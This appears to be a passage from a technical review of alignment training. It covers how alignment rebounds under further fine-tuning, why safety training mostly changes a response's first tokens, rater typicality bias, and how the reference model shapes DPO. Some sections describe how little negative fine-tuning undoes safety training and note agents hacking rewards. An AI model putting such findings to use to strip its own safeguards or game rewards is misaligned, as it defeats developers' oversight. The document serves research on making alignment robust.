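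The paper also defines its normalised compression rate as a constant minus the relative length of the code, so a higher value means better compression, but it then describes smaller values as better. In the theorem, the value rises as the amount of new data grows. Under the formula as written, adding unrelated data would therefore make the model compress the alignment data better, which is the opposite of forgetting. This leaves the case for elasticity dependent mainly on the experiments.

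### Whether training back is easier than training forward

To test whether models resist alignment, Ji and colleagues trained base models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and saved three checkpoints, one after each third of the data. They collected each checkpoint's responses to new prompts, then trained checkpoints on one another's responses. Training the first checkpoint on the second's responses moves it further toward alignment, while training the second on the first's responses moves it back toward the base model. If models do resist alignment, moving back should be easier than moving forward, with a lower training loss.

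The experiment compared three pairs of checkpoints for each of three Llama models on each of three datasets: general instructions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and safety conversations. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when training back toward the earlier checkpoint than when training forward. The gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, with losses between about 0.15 and 0.32. On the safety data, six of the nine gaps were smaller than 0.01. The paper gives no error bars for these losses, and the comparisons share checkpoints, so they amount to fewer than 27 independent tests.

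Even a consistent gap has other possible explanations. The loss on a set of responses is the sum of two terms:

$$\text{loss} = H(\text{responses}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{responses} \,\|\, \text{model})$$

The first term, the entropy, measures how varied the responses are, and training cannot reduce it. The second measures how far the model is from matching them. The forward and backward runs trained on different responses, so their entropies probably differed. If the later checkpoint wrote more varied responses, the forward loss would be higher even if both directions were equally easy to learn. The model had also passed through the earlier checkpoint on its way to the later one, and it may be easier to return a model to any state it recently left, whether or not that state is closer to pretraining.

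### How quickly later training reverses alignment

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe conversations in the other. Models that had seen more positive examples began with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower after a small amount of negative training. The decline then slowed.

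Ji and colleagues attribute the fast initial fall to rebound and the later levelling off to resistance, since by then the model is close to its pretrained distribution. But an ordinary learning curve also starts fast and then levels off.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. So did versions of TinyLlama trained on more text, over a range of 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. If this holds generally, alignment could become easier to undo as models grow. A simpler possibility is that larger and better-trained models learn any new behaviour from fewer examples. A 72-billion-parameter model also showed rebound, but one larger model from a slightly different series is weak evidence for the trend.

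Most of these runs used only SFT, so a KL penalty cannot explain the results. In further tests on film reviews, the pattern also appeared when DPO was used to reverse the earlier training, and when the negative examples came before the positive ones. The last result shows that rebound doesn't depend on the first round of training being the desirable one.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, confirmed that reversal is fast, using newer models and three random seeds per experiment. Reverse training quickly returned safety scores to their starting level, however long the first training had lasted. This gives little support to the idea that more alignment training makes reversal faster. Models that had learned to give harmful advice also lost the habit after a few steps of training on good advice.

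Huang and colleagues explain rebound by how narrow the model's current behaviour is. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull on the probability of an aligned response is

$$-p_{+}\sum_i a_i^2 + p_{-}\sum_i b_i^2$$

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities of an aligned and a non-aligned response, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the probabilities of each next token within those two groups. For a well-aligned model *p*₊ is close to 1, so the first term dominates and the pull is away from alignment. If every aligned response opens with the same token, the sum of squares is 1. With ten equally likely openings it is 0.1, and the pull is a tenth as strong. Nothing in the formula refers to pretraining.

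To test this, Huang and colleagues built four sets of safe responses to the same prompts. The first repeated a single refusal sentence, the second used ten refusal sentences, the third used a stronger model's responses, and the fourth used those responses rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the more varied sets became safer and lost that safety more slowly in a second round of training, even when that round used general instructions unrelated to safety. The result fits the theory, but the researchers could not measure the forces directly, and longer, more varied responses may help for other reasons too.

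Reversal also left traces of the earlier training. The researchers took models whose behaviour had returned to its starting level and measured the probability they still assigned to the responses from the first round. For Gemma-2-2B on the safety task, the average log-probability per token was −1.38 before either round. After both rounds, it was −1.15 if the first had lasted 128 steps and −1.04 if it had lasted 1,024. The second round used similar conversations, so it could account for part of the rise, but it would not easily explain why the rise was larger after a longer first round. Models with a longer first round also relearned the behaviour faster. So two models can behave the same way in tests and still respond very differently to further training.

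### Drift during ordinary fine-tuning

Further training can weaken alignment even when it doesn't oppose it. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless instruction examples, choosing those with the largest gradients, those with moderate gradients, or a random sample. A large gradient means that training on the example would change the model a lot. They then measured the KL divergence between each fine-tuned model and both its pretrained and aligned versions.

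| Model and examples | KL to pretrained model | KL to aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on examples with large gradients moved both models toward pretraining, as elasticity predicts. But the Llama model ended up much closer to its aligned version, so saying it reverted to pretraining would be an exaggeration. Many of these examples also had short answers where the aligned model would have written long ones, so some of the shift may reflect learning to be brief. When Bach and colleagues checked whether the gradients pointed back toward the pretrained parameters, they found a modest effect in the final layers and none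 in the middle ones. They call this evidence preliminary.

### Why safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, token by token, on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The KL divergence between them was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

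The aligned models' refusals were very uniform. The Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma model with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Starting a response with a refusal phrase prevents most harmful answers even in a base model. The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its response with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For the base Gemma model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so alignment training only had to make the opening more likely.

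With a KL penalty, this is the best possible solution whenever the opening determines the reward. Applying the formula for π\* one token at a time gives

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, \frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}$$

where *V* is the average of exp(*r*/β) over all the ways in which the reference might finish the response. Once the opening has determined the reward, *V* stops changing, the ratio is 1, and the optimal policy continues exactly as the reference would. Suppose the base model opens with a refusal 1% of the time and training raises this to 99%. The KL divergence is about 4.5 nats, all of it at the opening. Any change to later tokens would add to the penalty without earning more reward.

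But removing the penalty wouldn't solve the problem. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that the part of the training signal that reduces harm also disappears once earlier tokens have settled whether the response is harmful. The proof tracks the expected harm of a response as the model writes it. A token matters only if choosing it over another changes the expected harm, and Young measures its importance by how much it contributes to the variance in harm.

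Suppose a model refuses half the time, and refusals have a harm of 0. When it starts to comply, it switches to a refusal at a later token 10% of the time, and otherwise the response has a harm of 1. After the opening, the expected harm is either 0 or 0.9, which contributes a variance of 0.2025. The later token contributes 0.045, so the opening accounts for 82% of the total variance. If the model never switched, the opening would account for all of it. Young shows that, for small departures from the base model, the KL divergence at each token grows at most in proportion to the variance that token contributes, provided that the parameters for different positions are separate.

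Real models use the same parameters at every position, so changes to the opening can alter later tokens as a side effect. Young shows that these side effects are uncorrelated with expected harm after the point where harm is determined. A high KL divergence late in a response is therefore not enough to show that safety training has reached that far. The paper contains no experiments, and its strictest result applies only if the first few tokens fully determine the response's harm, which is not the case when a response opens with a refusal and then answers the question.

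The pattern also appears in SFT, which compares the model's predictions with every token of an example refusal. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that the model learns little from later tokens because the base model already predicts them well once a refusal has begun. Their proof assumes that the probability of each later token approaches 1, which would leave almost no training signal, but they measured average probabilities of about 0.5 in two Llama base models. That is high for open-ended text but still leaves a substantial signal, so the argument explains why predictions of later tokens change less, not why they would stop changing.

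Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, argue that the opening tokens also receive a stronger training signal because they influence every prediction after them. In a Llama model, they measured a KL divergence from the base model that fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to 0.5 by around the twentieth token, so later predictions still changed, but less. The preference data may also contribute, since Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that what distinguishes preferred responses often appears in their early tokens.

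Alignment training can change behavior further into a response when it includes situations missing from ordinary data. People rarely write examples in which someone begins a harmful answer and then stops, and a policy that always refuses never produces such cases for the reward model to score. Qi and colleagues (2024) added examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which increased the difference from the base model at later tokens. Young's theory explains why this could work. If, at some point in a harmful answer, the base model would turn back 1% of the time, an extra reward of 5β for turning back raises the optimal probability to 60%.

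Other training methods have also produced deeper changes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses. Its method averaged 9.0 between the 20th and 100th tokens, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts but low on general ones. The curriculum learning result is stronger evidence of deep alignment because it measures the unsafe tokens directly, while high KL late in a response can be a side effect.

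A model's internal state may also contain information about harm that its responses don't show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn at different points in a response and examined the model's internal state at each one. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart as the response went on. So even when changes in a model's output are shallow, its internal state can still provide a good signal of harm later in the response.

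Refusals suit shallow training unusually well because the first words usually decide the outcome. An answer that repeats a misconception, however, can open the same way as a correct one, so the reward remains uncertain until the sentence that contains the error. The theory would then predict the largest changes around that sentence, wherever it comes.

### Cognitive biases that depend on the pretrained model

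Some habits become visible only after fine-tuning but still depend on pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number in a question. They measured each bias by comparing a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a version that invites the bias. Scores range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and positive scores mean bias in the expected direction.

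They began with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose usual fine-tuned versions had quite different biases:

| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

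(The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes. Belief bias is judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.)

These differences could come from the pretrained models or from the fine-tuning data. To find out which, the researchers fine-tuned each model on both its own instruction data and the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. When they grouped the resulting models by their overall pattern of biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets supported the same conclusion.

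This is good evidence that the choice of pretrained model matters more than the choice between these instruction datasets. Most of the pretrained scores in the table are near zero, though, so the results don't show that the biases were already active before fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning then brings out. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the effect may not come entirely from their pretraining text. The swapped versions used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and might limit how much fine-tuning could change. If the pattern holds, switching instruction datasets will often do little to remove such biases, and developers may do better to change the pretraining data.

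### Raters who prefer familiar text

Even unlimited training with no penalty would preserve a habit if the reward favoured it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that human annotators systematically prefer familiar, typical text. Researchers call this typicality bias, and *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposed it as a cause of the loss of diversity after alignment training.

The formula for π\* shows how this bias would interact with a KL penalty. Suppose that typical text is text to which the reference gives a high probability, and that the reward model learns the true reward plus α times the response's log-probability under the reference. The optimal policy is then

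$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The bias raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes common responses even more common. In the three-response example, the bad habit and the good answer have reference odds of 70 to 30. If the two had equal true rewards, setting α equal to β would change these odds to about 85 to 15. A smaller β makes the exponent larger, so a weaker penalty would make the habit stronger.

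If the good answer's true reward is higher by 1, it becomes more likely than the habit only when

$$\alpha + \beta < \frac{1}{\log(0.70/0.299)} \approx 1.18$$

Without typicality bias, a small enough β always satisfies this condition. If α is greater than 1.18, no β does, because the reward model scores the habit above the good answer. A moderate bias could help by also lowering the reward of rare exploits. In this example, any α above about 0.35 gives the exploit a lower reward than the good answer. Typicality bias therefore acts like a second penalty for leaving the reference, but it is part of the reward, so it remains when developers remove the KL penalty.

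Using a language model as the judge may not avoid the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier findings that model judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Its own main result is that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases the model's preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Any such preference would then come mostly from pretraining, so a judge that learned from the same web pages as the policy could reward the habits that alignment training is supposed to remove.

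## How the reference shapes learning in DPO

For each pair of responses in the data, the DPO loss depends on how much more the policy favours the preferred response than the reference does. The reference enters the loss only through this comparison, and DPO never samples from the policy or measures its KL divergence from the reference. If the reference strongly favours the rejected response, the policy can improve on the reference a great deal and still favour that response. How often this happens, and how much harm it does, depends on β and on which model serves as the reference.

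### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Nobody can compute *Z*, but it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Let *m* be a model's margin on a pair, meaning the log-probability it gives the preferred response *y*₊ minus the log-probability it gives the rejected response *y*₋. Then

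$$r(y_+) - r(y_-) = \beta\,(m_{\pi^*} - m_{\text{ref}})$$

Like an RLHF reward model, DPO assumes that the probability of a person preferring *y*₊ is the logistic function σ of this difference. Replacing π\* with the policy in training gives a loss that needs no reward model:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\pi - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\; \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_{\text{ref}} - m_\pi)\big)\; \nabla m_\pi$$

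The last factor is the direction that raises the policy margin fastest. The middle factor, a weight between 0 and 1, is the only one that contains the reference. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, therefore describe the reference as a "data weight adjuster". The policy normally starts as a copy of the reference, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. A pair's weight then falls as its policy margin rises above its reference margin.

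### When a pair counts as learned too early

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with β = 1. The reference margin is −3, so the reference gives the rejected response about 20 times the probability of the preferred one. Training has raised the policy margin to −1, so the policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. But because the policy margin is already 2 above the reference margin, the weight on this pair has fallen from 0.5 to σ(−2), or 0.119, and the loss has fallen by more than 80%, from 0.69 to 0.13. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. If the loss ignored the reference, the weight would be σ(1), or 0.73.

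The weight never reaches zero, so enough further training could still correct the pair. In practice, training stops after a few passes through the data, and until then pairs with larger weights dominate the updates.

The problem is much milder at small values of β. In one dataset, the reference margins of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a standard deviation of about 47 nats. If a pair has a reference margin of −47 nats, its weight when the policy gives both responses equal probability is 0.009 if β is 0.1, but 0.385 if β is 0.01.

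Premature satisfaction also results partly from the KL penalty itself. In the three-response example, the reference margin of the good answer over the bad habit is −0.85, and the good answer's reward is higher by 1. At β = 4, the optimal policy under the KL penalty has a margin of −0.60, so it still gives the bad habit a higher probability. The DPO loss would be lowest at this same policy if 73% of people chose the good answer, as the logistic model predicts.

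*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only when the optimal policy ranks every pair correctly, that is, when every preferred response meets the earlier condition for becoming more likely than the rejected one. This condition is a useful test of whether the penalty will preserve a wrong order, but it doesn't determine whether DPO and RLHF diverge. If the data accurately reflect the proportions of human choices, the two methods have the same optimum whether or not the condition holds. If each pair has only one label, DPO has no finite optimum on any pair, even those the reference ranks correctly, because a larger margin always lowers the loss.

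### How often the reference is wrong

A better reference reduces the problem, but much of it remains. Yuan and colleagues measured reference margins on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs, under three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, an SFT model, and a model trained further with SimPO, a reference-free method. The stronger versions ranked more pairs correctly, but even the SimPO model ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly.

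Yang and colleagues report a similar figure for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where 45.5% of pairs failed their condition at β = 0.1. The preferred response's reward advantage, divided by β, averaged 0.20 nats, far less than the 47-nat spread of the reference margins, so the 45.5% is close to the share of pairs that the reference ranks wrongly.

Many of these "wrong" rankings may reflect length, because every extra token lowers a response's log-probability. If each token lowers it by half a nat on average, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one has a log-probability 50 nats lower, however good it is. A negative reference margin is therefore weak evidence that the reference has an undesirable tendency.

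### Ignoring the reference when it is wrong

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid-DPO, changes one term of the loss. It replaces the reference margin with zero whenever that margin is negative:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\pi - \max\{0,\, m_{\text{ref}}\})\big)$$

When the reference prefers the right response, training is the same as in DPO. When it prefers the wrong one, the weight depends only on the policy's own margin, which raises the weight from 0.119 to 0.73 in the worked example.

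They tested the change on Llama-3-8B, using UltraFeedback and the same SFT starting point for each method. The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compared each policy's responses with GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long responses. The last column shows how often the policy gave the preferred response in a held-out pair a higher probability than the other response.

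| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO plus SFT on preferred responses | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| Hybrid-DPO, clipping only | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |
| Hybrid-DPO, full version | 34.7% | 33.6% | not given |

The full version also uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and requires an extra margin of 10 nats on every pair. The paper's headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from this version. Across two Llama models and both win rates, the full version beat DPO by 8.9 points on average, and clipping alone accounted for 4.7 of those points.

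The gains did not extend to every skill. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 74.8% of grade-school maths problems before preference training, 73.5% after DPO and 70.3% after Hybrid-DPO. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Hybrid-DPO beat DPO in three of four settings. When training started from the SFT version of Llama-3-8B, for example, Hybrid-DPO scored 42.8% and DPO scored 37.9%. This fits the idea that clipping helps a policy unlearn mistakes, although the other two changes may have contributed.

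Clipping also relies on the labels being right. If the reference and the label disagree, either could be wrong. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that with very noisy labels, their method may fit more of the noise than DPO does.

Yang and colleagues used the same clipping rule as a baseline for their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization, which requires an additional margin that depends on the reference probabilities. Clipping reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for their method. They did not report ordinary DPO under the same conditions, so the comparison doesn't show whether clipping helped. Their own method is also hard to assess, because the experiments presumably used a rescaled version of the margin. In their formula, the margin grows with the inverse of each response's probability, which would be astronomically large for whole responses.

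They also deliberately made references worse by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. The share of pairs that the reference ranked wrongly rose from 53% to 60% across the three versions. DPO reached win rates of 15% to 17%, while the new method reached 24% to 28%. But the policy started from the same damaged model that served as the reference, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the bad reference and how much from the bad starting point.

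### Why correct rankings are not enough

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, on common preference datasets. Most of the models gave the preferred response the higher probability less than 60% of the time.

To see how DPO contributed, they trained three models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and tracked individual preference pairs. In their most detailed example, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the loss fell steadily but rankings seldom changed. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from larger margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

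In DPO, the average loss can fall a long way while the policy still misranks the pairs that the reference ranks worst. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a log-probability that is *c* lower than the rejected response's, a margin of −*c*. The policy ranks that pair correctly only once its loss on the pair is at or below −log σ(β*c*). Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference. At β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.31 for a pair with a reference margin of −10, and to 0.009 for a pair with a margin of −47.

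Chen and colleagues also calculated how well an ideal policy would rank pairs. If a fraction *a* of raters prefer one response, perfect training raises its margin by

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If three-quarters of raters prefer one response to another, the ideal policy widens the log-probability gap in its favour, relative to the reference, by 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 110 at β = 0.01. On one dataset, the ideal policy would typically have ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly, while the actual models managed 40% to 42%. The figure for the ideal policy is generous because it assumes perfect optimisation and treats a unanimous vote as near certainty. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens, to adjust for length, raised the actual models' accuracy to 53% or 54%.

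A policy could learn to rank these pairs perfectly and still write badly. Any particular long response has negligible probability, so users will almost never see either response in a pair, and what they do see depends on the rest of the distribution. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, while the policy was close to the reference. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. In another experiment, they multiplied the reference margin in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2, and found that ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the reference had more influence.

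Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that the only evaluation that respects both people's preferences and how often responses occur is a form of win rate, and that DPO does not optimise it. The case for correcting wrong reference margins therefore has to rest on the quality of what the policy writes. Ranking accuracy can still give a clue to what happened in training.

### How strong the penalty should be

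In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested DPO with different values of β, with no reference, and with stronger models as the reference. They started from two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one based on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained both on UltraFeedback for up to three passes and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

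In the first experiment, each SFT model served as its own reference. Scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and ranking accuracy is the share of validation pairs that the policy itself ranked correctly.

| β | Mistral, score | Mistral, ranking accuracy | Tulu, score | Tulu, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
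| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

The best settings were 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu, well below the 0.1 that earlier recipes for both models had used. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also did best at 0.02. With only 804 test prompts, sampling error is about a point, so the difference between 16.06 and 16.25 is well within that error. The drop in scores at even smaller values is clearer, especially for Tulu, which scored below its starting point at 0.01 and stopped producing usable text at 0.005.

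Ranking accuracy kept rising throughout, but the Tulu model that ranked pairs best could no longer write. This is strong evidence against treating correct rankings as the goal. It also suggests that Chen and colleagues' low accuracies were partly due to the large β values common at the time.

Liu and colleagues examined individual tokens to find the cause of the collapse. At small β, most tokens changed moderately, but a few became far less likely than under the reference, some by 10 nats on average, or a factor of about 22,000. Among common tokens, the token that ends a response lost the most probability, and responses became longer as β fell. DPO constrains the difference between two whole responses, so it doesn't directly prevent extreme changes to a single token.

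### What happens without the reference

The second experiment tested whether the Mistral model needed a reference. Liu and colleagues compared DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), with two alternatives and left the rest of the method unchanged.

The first alternative drops the reference and uses β log π(*y*|*x*) as the reward. They prove that this corresponds to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. This bonus is the same as a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution, so the method implicitly assumes a prior under which gibberish is as likely as good English.

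The second alternative rewards responses from which one could guess the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this amounts to replacing the usual reference with the SFT model's probability of the response without a prompt, so there is still a reference, but it doesn't depend on the prompt.

| Method | Score | Ranking accuracy | Average length | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 | – |
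| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
| No reference | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |
| Reference without the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |

Both alternatives improved on the SFT model, but neither matched DPO. The reference-free version again had the best rankings but the lowest score of the three, and its responses were about twice as long as DPO's. It needed a very large β, which makes the weight on a pair drop to almost nothing as soon as the policy ranks the pair correctly. Because there was no reference to limit how far margins grow, this drop in weight may have been the main protection against collapse.

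Tuning β also reversed a comparison with ORPO, a reference-free method. ORPO had scored 14.7 under similar conditions, better than the 13.42 of an existing Mistral model that used DPO at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, DPO scored 16.25. Comparisons between DPO and a rival method therefore mean little unless both have been tuned.

These results show that removing the reference from DPO, and changing nothing else, makes it worse. They don't rule out methods that replace the reference with another form of regularisation.

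### Whether a stronger reference helps

The third experiment used the same two SFT models as policies, but with stronger models as the reference. The table shows the best score for each combination, with the best β in brackets.

| Reference | Reference's own score | Mistral policy | Tulu policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own SFT model | 7.57 or 8.50 | 16.25 (0.01) | 10.46 (0.02) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 (1) | 7.85 (1) |
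| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 (0.01) | 11.17 (1) |

The stronger Mistral model worked well as a reference for the Mistral policy, but the Tulu policy trained with it ended below its starting score and degenerated at β of 0.1 or less. Using Llama 3 as the reference helped Tulu slightly and did not help Mistral. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only when it is compatible with the policy, probably through a shared architecture or pretraining data. A shared vocabulary seems unnecessary, since Llama 3 helped Tulu even though the two models divide text into different tokens.

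The evidence for compatibility is weak because it comes from only four combinations and the explanation came after the results. Tulu also came from Llama 2, a different pretrained model from Llama 3. Tulu's gain of 0.7 points is within sampling error. The large gain for Mistral is more convincing, but the policy still scored no higher than its reference, so a developer who already had that reference model could have used it instead.

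The best β was much larger with a suitable stronger reference, and the loss explains why. Yang and colleagues show that as β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches

$$\max(0,\; m_{\text{ref}} - m_\pi)$$

Training then raises each margin until it matches the reference's, and stops. With margins of tens of nats, β = 1 is already close to this limit. A policy that starts from the reference can hardly change, while a policy trained with a better model as its reference learns to copy that model's margins wherever they are larger. At β = 0.01 most weights stay fairly near 0.5, so the choice of reference matters less. This fits the results for the Mistral policy with the Llama 3 reference, which scored 9.59 at β = 1 but 15.37 at β = 0.01, close to its score with its own SFT model as the reference. It doesn't explain why Tulu collapsed with the Mistral reference.

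### Making a better reference from the same data

A compatible stronger model may not exist, but a developer can make one. Pan and colleagues' method, Pre-DPO, does so in three steps:

1. Train the SFT model with DPO or SimPO in the usual way.
2. Use the trained model as the reference.
3. Go back to the original SFT model and train it with DPO on the same data, using the new reference.

The pairs now have different weights from the first update onward. If β is 0.1, a pair whose margin rose by 20 nats in the first run starts the second with a weight of 0.88, a pair whose margin did not change starts at 0.5, and one whose margin fell by 20 nats starts at 0.12. The second run therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model learned best in the first.

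Pan and colleagues tested this on Llama models with 3 billion parameters and Qwen models with 7 billion, tuning the settings for each method. On average, Pre-DPO improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points and the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, by 2.6 points, though one of the eight Arena-Hard comparisons showed a small loss. The extra computation alone did not explain the gain. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one pass of DPO gave a win rate of 36.3% and two passes gave 35.2%, while Pre-DPO gave 39.3% with the same computation as two passes. The best β was usually larger for Pre-DPO than for ordinary DPO, as Liu and colleagues had found with stronger references.

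To check whether the new reference needs to have seen the same pairs, the Pre-DPO researchers split the preference data in half. On the first half, DPO scored 11.6%, while Pre-DPO scored 13.9% with a reference trained on that half and 12.9% with one trained on the other. On the second half, Pre-DPO made almost no difference: DPO scored 13.9%, and Pre-DPO scored 14.1% with a reference trained on the same half and 13.8% with one trained on the other. Liu and colleagues had earlier tried much the same method on their Mistral model and gained only about half a point, from 16.24 to 16.75. The improvement is probably real but modest, and it varies with the data.

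Pre-DPO and Hybrid-DPO reweight the data in nearly opposite ways. Pre-DPO gives less weight to pairs on which its reference disagrees with the label, because it treats them as too difficult or in conflict with the rest of the data. Hybrid-DPO gives such pairs more weight, because it treats the reference as mistaken. Yet both report gains over DPO on the same benchmarks. One possible reason is that both tend to keep weights higher late in training, so the policy learns more from the same data. Hybrid-DPO's controlled comparison used a single learning rate and β for both methods, and a better-tuned DPO might have narrowed the gap. A direct test would compare Pre-DPO and Hybrid-DPO on data with a known share of wrong labels, where Pre-DPO should do better if its explanation is right.

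Neither method corrects bad habits that are missing from the pairs. If the data compare a good answer only with an exploit, the loss does not directly penalise the reference's most common bad habit. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) addresses this by adding a third response, which the reference generates by always picking the most likely next token. Training keeps the usual DPO loss on the pair and adds a penalty for giving the third response a high probability. The penalty's strength depends on the policy margin. The reference thus provides examples for the policy to move away from. However, the third response may be good, so the penalty could remove good habits as well as bad ones.

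### What instruction-following benchmarks cannot show about safety

Almost all the evidence for these choices comes from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which give a policy ordinary requests and measure how often a judge model prefers its responses. A higher win rate is weak evidence of whether a policy refuses harmful requests, resists manipulation or hacks its reward when it acts as an agent.

Rare failures are also easy to miss in averages over a few hundred prompts. A policy that does something dangerous once in a thousand prompts, on average, has a 45% chance of never doing so in a test of 804. If it does so once, the win rate falls by at most about an eighth of a percentage point, far less than the sampling error.

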